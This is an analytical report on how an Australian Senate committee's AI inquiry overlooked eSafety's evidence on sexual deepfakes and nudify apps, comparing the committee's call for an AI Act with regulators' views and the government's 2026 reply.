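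Inman Grant now has the power she asked for in July 2024. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* records that the review of the Online Safety Act recommended letting eSafety order the removal of nudify apps and websites. The government put this into the Digital Duty of Care Act. According to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*, eSafety can already issue removal and blocking notices against services "predominantly designed or used" to make fake nudes. Platforms that ignore removal notices also face higher penalties.

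Blocking could be especially useful against overseas companies, which may ignore an Australian notice, as Rotondo did. It may work less well against services that reappear under a new name. The word "predominantly" would probably exclude general-purpose image generators that people sometimes misuse from the new power, so eSafety would have to rely on the industry standard and the broader duty of care for those.

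## How did the final report use the evidence?

The committee does not appear to have used eSafety's evidence. It cites neither eSafety nor the joint submission in the first five chapters of the final report, or in most of the sixth and last. In those parts, the phrase "online safety" appears only in quotations from government papers. One of these is a 2023 discussion paper that lists online safety laws among the existing rules that might already provide safeguards.

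The omission is most noticeable in chapter 2, where the committee lists Australian AI policy measures since 2019. The list includes a postgraduate training programme and three research papers from the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, but leaves out eSafety's search engine code and its standard for AI services. Most items on the list were voluntary guidance, consultations or funding programmes, whereas eSafety's rules were binding or about to become so. The committee also lists five other parliamentary inquiries that touched on AI, but not the one into the deepfake bill.

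This led to at least one overstatement. In its chapter on automated decisions, the committee wrote that there were "currently no transparency requirements in relation to AI", but eSafety could already make companies report on the safety of their generative AI, and the joint submission had told the committee so. The committee was mostly thinking, though, of people who want to know how a computer reached a decision about them, and eSafety's notices don't help with that.

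### Fraud, elections and voice actors

Deepfakes do come up several times in the report. The committee's general discussion of them takes up four paragraphs, based on three written submissions:

- The Law Council of Australia warned that people would mistake AI-made material for the real thing and act on it, which gives scammers a strong incentive to use it.
- A data analytics hub at RMIT University, in Melbourne, mentioned cyberbullying of individuals and fake bad reviews of businesses, but thought the biggest threat was a broad loss of social trust.
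- The Department of Home Affairs described three threats to democracy. Floods of AI-written letters could mislead politicians about what voters want, smear campaigns could distort elections, and people could stop trusting information altogether.

The committee called this kind of damage to democracy "perhaps one of the most significant risks of AI". The closest the passage comes to eSafety's work is the RMIT hub's mention of cyberbullying, which the committee doesn't follow up.

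Chapter 4 has a longer passage on artists. Musicians' organisations were worried about cheap imitations of popular performers, and voice actors were worried about companies cloning their voices from small samples. Joseph Mitchell, of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, spoke of the "theft of voice, body and movement". The committee agreed that copying someone's voice was a moral problem as well as a financial one, because a voice is an intrinsic part of a person. The committee made this argument only for people who earn a living from their voice or appearance, though it applies at least as strongly to someone whose face appears in fake pornography.

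In its summary of the risks of AI at the end of chapter 2, the committee named bias, factual errors, social scoring, facial recognition databases and help with designing chemical weapons, but did not mention deepfakes.

The committee seems to have ignored the whole subject of sexual deepfakes, not just eSafety's evidence on it. The main passages on deepfakes don't cite any other source on sexual images either. They make no use of Human Rights Watch or the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children Australia, which might have supplied such evidence. A lawyer from Human Rights Watch did testify in July, but the committee cites her only on the transparency of automated decisions. (Two other footnotes name Human Rights Watch by mistake, when they refer to the submission from Digital Rights Watch.) The passages on deepfakes also don't cite any of the four written answers that senators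 had received on the subject.

The final report mentions pictures of children once, in discussing the data Meta uses to train AI. Meta told the committee that it did not use data from the accounts of under-18s. Senators asked whether this protected children whose parents had posted photos of them, and Meta didn't answer. The question was about privacy and consent, and the committee did not consider how someone might use a nudify app on such a photo.

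The committee's main worry about deepfakes was their use in elections, the subject of its interim report and that report's five recommendations. But after the US election in November 2024, it found relatively few reports of deepfakes meant to sway voters. Some of the most notable fakes, such as videos that claimed to show ballot fraud, had not involved AI. The committee still reaffirmed its interim recommendations. The Australian Government (2026) reported that AI had not interfered with the running of Australia's 2025 election and was unlikely to have affected trust in the results.

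Two elections are too few to show that the risk is small, and the committee could not have known about the second. But the committee gave most of its attention to this risk, which was still largely hypothetical, when eSafety was already dealing with people whom deepfakes had harmed.

### Three ways to regulate AI

The committee's main recommendation also went against what the regulators wanted. In September 2024 the government had proposed three ways of putting its mandatory guardrails into law:

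| Option | How it would work | Closest supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Domain-specific | Add the guardrails to existing laws, one field at a time | DP-REG's 2023 position |
| 2. Framework | Pass a framework law and amend existing laws to fit it | eSafety and DP-REG, October 2024 |
| 3. Whole of economy | Pass a new AI Act | The committee |

DP-REG took its position before these options were set out. In its 2023 response to the government's discussion paper on safe and responsible AI, it favoured using or strengthening existing frameworks. The paper drew 510 submissions. According to the government, industry groups also tended to favour this approach, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new laws. DP-REG repeated its view in the joint submission to the committee.

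The committee rejected the first option because it thought separate reforms would leave gaps and inconsistencies between laws. It saw merit in the other two, but preferred an AI Act. Recommendation 1 of Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) calls for "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation to regulate high-risk uses of AI".

In weighing the options, the committee wrote that arguments for adapting existing laws came "particularly from the big tech companies". This is a little misleading, because Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, had also told it to start with existing laws and add new ones where AI had created gaps. The public broadcaster SBS, the Governance Institute of Australia and four regulators in the joint submission had made similar points. The regulators' support doesn't settle the matter, since they get their powers from the current system and so have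 their own reasons for wanting to keep it. But a reader of the committee's summary would not learn that they supported this approach.

### eSafety's case against an AI Act

eSafety's *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, its October 2024 response to the proposal, supported mandatory guardrails and backed the second option in principle. It raised two main objections to a separate AI Act.

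eSafety argued that a law about a single technology would be hard to keep up to date, and asked whether each new technology would need its own Act if AI did. It also argued that a separate AI regulator would duplicate existing work and confuse both companies and the public.

eSafety matched its existing rules and powers to the proposed guardrails to show the overlap. The search engine code alone broadly matched four of them. Across the codes, the standards, the Basic Online Safety Expectations and its transparency notices, eSafety found a match for seven of the ten guardrails. The three without a match include human oversight and a way for people to challenge an AI system's decisions about them. eSafety's rules also cover only online services, so the overlap doesn't extend to other uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants.

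eSafety attached conditions to its support for a framework law. It wanted regulators to share a set of broad definitions, but each to enforce the guardrails in its own field. It also asked for easier sharing of information, more technical expertise for regulators, and a system for sending complaints to the right office.

The committee's position was closer to eSafety's than its choice of option suggests. It admitted that an AI Act could duplicate existing rules and said the government should keep duplication to a minimum. It also wanted to leave room for targeted changes to other laws, so the Online Safety Act could have continued alongside the new one. Recommendation 1 doesn't specify who would enforce an AI Act, so it is unclear whether eSafety would have faced a rival regulator.

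eSafety and the committee disagreed mainly about how the law should cope with rapid change. eSafety thought an Act about AI would date quickly, whereas the committee thought Parliament would struggle to keep updating many separate laws. The history of deepfakes partly supports both views. The broadly worded civil ban on image-based abuse already covered deepfakes, but Parliament had to amend the criminal law.

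The committee could perhaps have considered eSafety's October submission. It clearly followed the guardrails consultation, because it refers to responses from the Law Council, the Tech Council of Australia and some of the large AI developers. It doesn't mention the responses from eSafety or DP-REG, though they may not have been public in time.

### Which AI counts as high-risk?

Recommendations 2 and 3 are about which uses of AI the new Act should cover. The committee wanted general principles plus a list of examples, because it thought a list alone might miss new uses and principles alone would leave companies unsure whether the law applied to them.

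The committee wanted the list to include general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. One reason was that people can use these models for almost anything. The other was the conduct of the companies developing them, which the committee accused of secrecy, of taking copyrighted work and personal information without permission, and of avoiding its questions. Some had objected that the duties would be burdensome, but the committee replied that anyone who could afford to develop such models could afford to comply.

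eSafety broadly supported the government's draft principles, but worried that they were too general to capture some of the harms it dealt with. Its main example was the nudify app. The draft seemed to class these apps as a risk to the economy and society at large, and eSafety wanted the government to recognise them as a risk to the rights and safety of individuals too. It also thought that a principle covering "physical or mental" safety was too narrow, because it could leave out emotional harm, for instance when someone uses AI to control a partner.

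As well as raising concerns about nudify apps, eSafety reported that criminals were using face-swapping software on video calls to trap victims. It expected chatbots to start automating sexual extortion and the grooming of children.

A month later, the committee put deepfakes in the category that eSafety had found inadequate, harm to the economy and society. In discussing the draft principles in chapter 4, it gave the effect of deepfakes on "particular creative professions" as an example of this harm, but did not mention the people in the images.

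Recommendation 2 could still have solved eSafety's problem, because the government could have named nudify apps on the list. But the committee asked for only two specific things to be included: general-purpose models and uses of AI that affect people's rights at work. A nudify app might have fallen under the general principles, or the Act might have covered it indirectly through the company that supplied the underlying model.

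The other senators' comments probably didn't fill the gap. The Coalition dissented but, according to the Australian Government, commented on all 13 recommendations without proposing alternatives. The government's reply deals with the four Greens recommendations under data centres, AI adoption, work, copyright and automated decisions. It deals with only two of David Pocock's four under AI safety and regulation, the part that includes online safety.

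### Why might the committee have left eSafety out?

The committee gave no reason, but the most likely explanation is that eSafety's subject had no obvious place in the report. After the introduction, the chapters cover regulation, the AI industry, work, automated decisions and the environment. None is about people using AI to harm each other. The interim report had already covered elections. The final report's recommendations don't mention deepfakes, children or online safety. Three are about an AI Act, three about work, three about creative industries, two about automated decisions, and one each about Australia's AI capability and its infrastructure.

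The hearings probably reinforced this. The committee wrote that it spent a significant amount of its time on general-purpose models and the companies behind them. Its frustration with Amazon, Google and Meta is evident throughout the chapters on regulation and copyright. eSafety had no witness at the hearings who could have turned the discussion to other subjects.

But the lack of a witness can't be the whole explanation, because the committee's general discussion of deepfakes relies entirely on written submissions, and it could have quoted the joint submission in the same way. eSafety also mostly described its existing work and asked for nothing, and a submission without requests is easier to overlook, especially among 245. That isn't a full explanation either, because the committee quoted descriptive passages from government departments, including Home Affairs on where Australians were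 already using AI.

The committee may also have thought that the deepfake bill had dealt with the matter, but it explained when it was leaving other subjects to someone else. It referred questions about surveillance and job losses to a House of Representatives inquiry, citing a lack of time, and left much of the copyright problem to a government reference group. It gave no such explanation for sexual deepfakes, which makes it more likely that the subject wasn't on its agenda.

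### What the government did with the recommendations

The Australian Government's 2026 reply dealt with Recommendations 1 to 3 together with four others and did not say which it accepted, but its general approach amounts to a rejection of the AI Act. The government said that existing laws, including those on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and online safety, would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI. This is close to what the regulators in DP-REG had favoured in 2023, and to the first option, which the committee had explicitly rejected.

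The government's main new measure was an AI Safety Institute, funded with A$29.8 million over four years. The institute will test the most advanced models and help ministers and regulators keep the law up to date. It will not be a regulator, so enforcement stays with offices such as eSafety, but it could provide some of the technical help that eSafety had asked for.

The government does not mention the mandatory guardrails in its reply, or propose a common framework law for high-risk AI, which was eSafety's preferred way of introducing them. It seems to have dropped both, although eSafety, DP-REG and the committee had all supported guardrails in some form. The government has not adopted a separate AI Act either, an option eSafety had argued against.

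The reply was more specific on some of the committee's other subjects. The government ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would have made it easier to train AI on copyrighted work without permission. It was still developing a legal framework for automated decisions in government services. It also pointed to a 2024 bill that would have required labels on digitally altered election material, but said it would consider any changes to electoral law after another parliamentary inquiry.

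Online safety is much more prominent in the government's reply than in the committee's report. The government's first examples of its work on AI harms are the Online Safety Act, which it says eSafety enforces, and its plan for a digital duty of care. It then cites the 2024 law on sexual deepfakes and a commitment to restrict access to nudify tools through app stores and search engines. It also acknowledges that AI-facilitated abuse falls disproportionately on women and girls.
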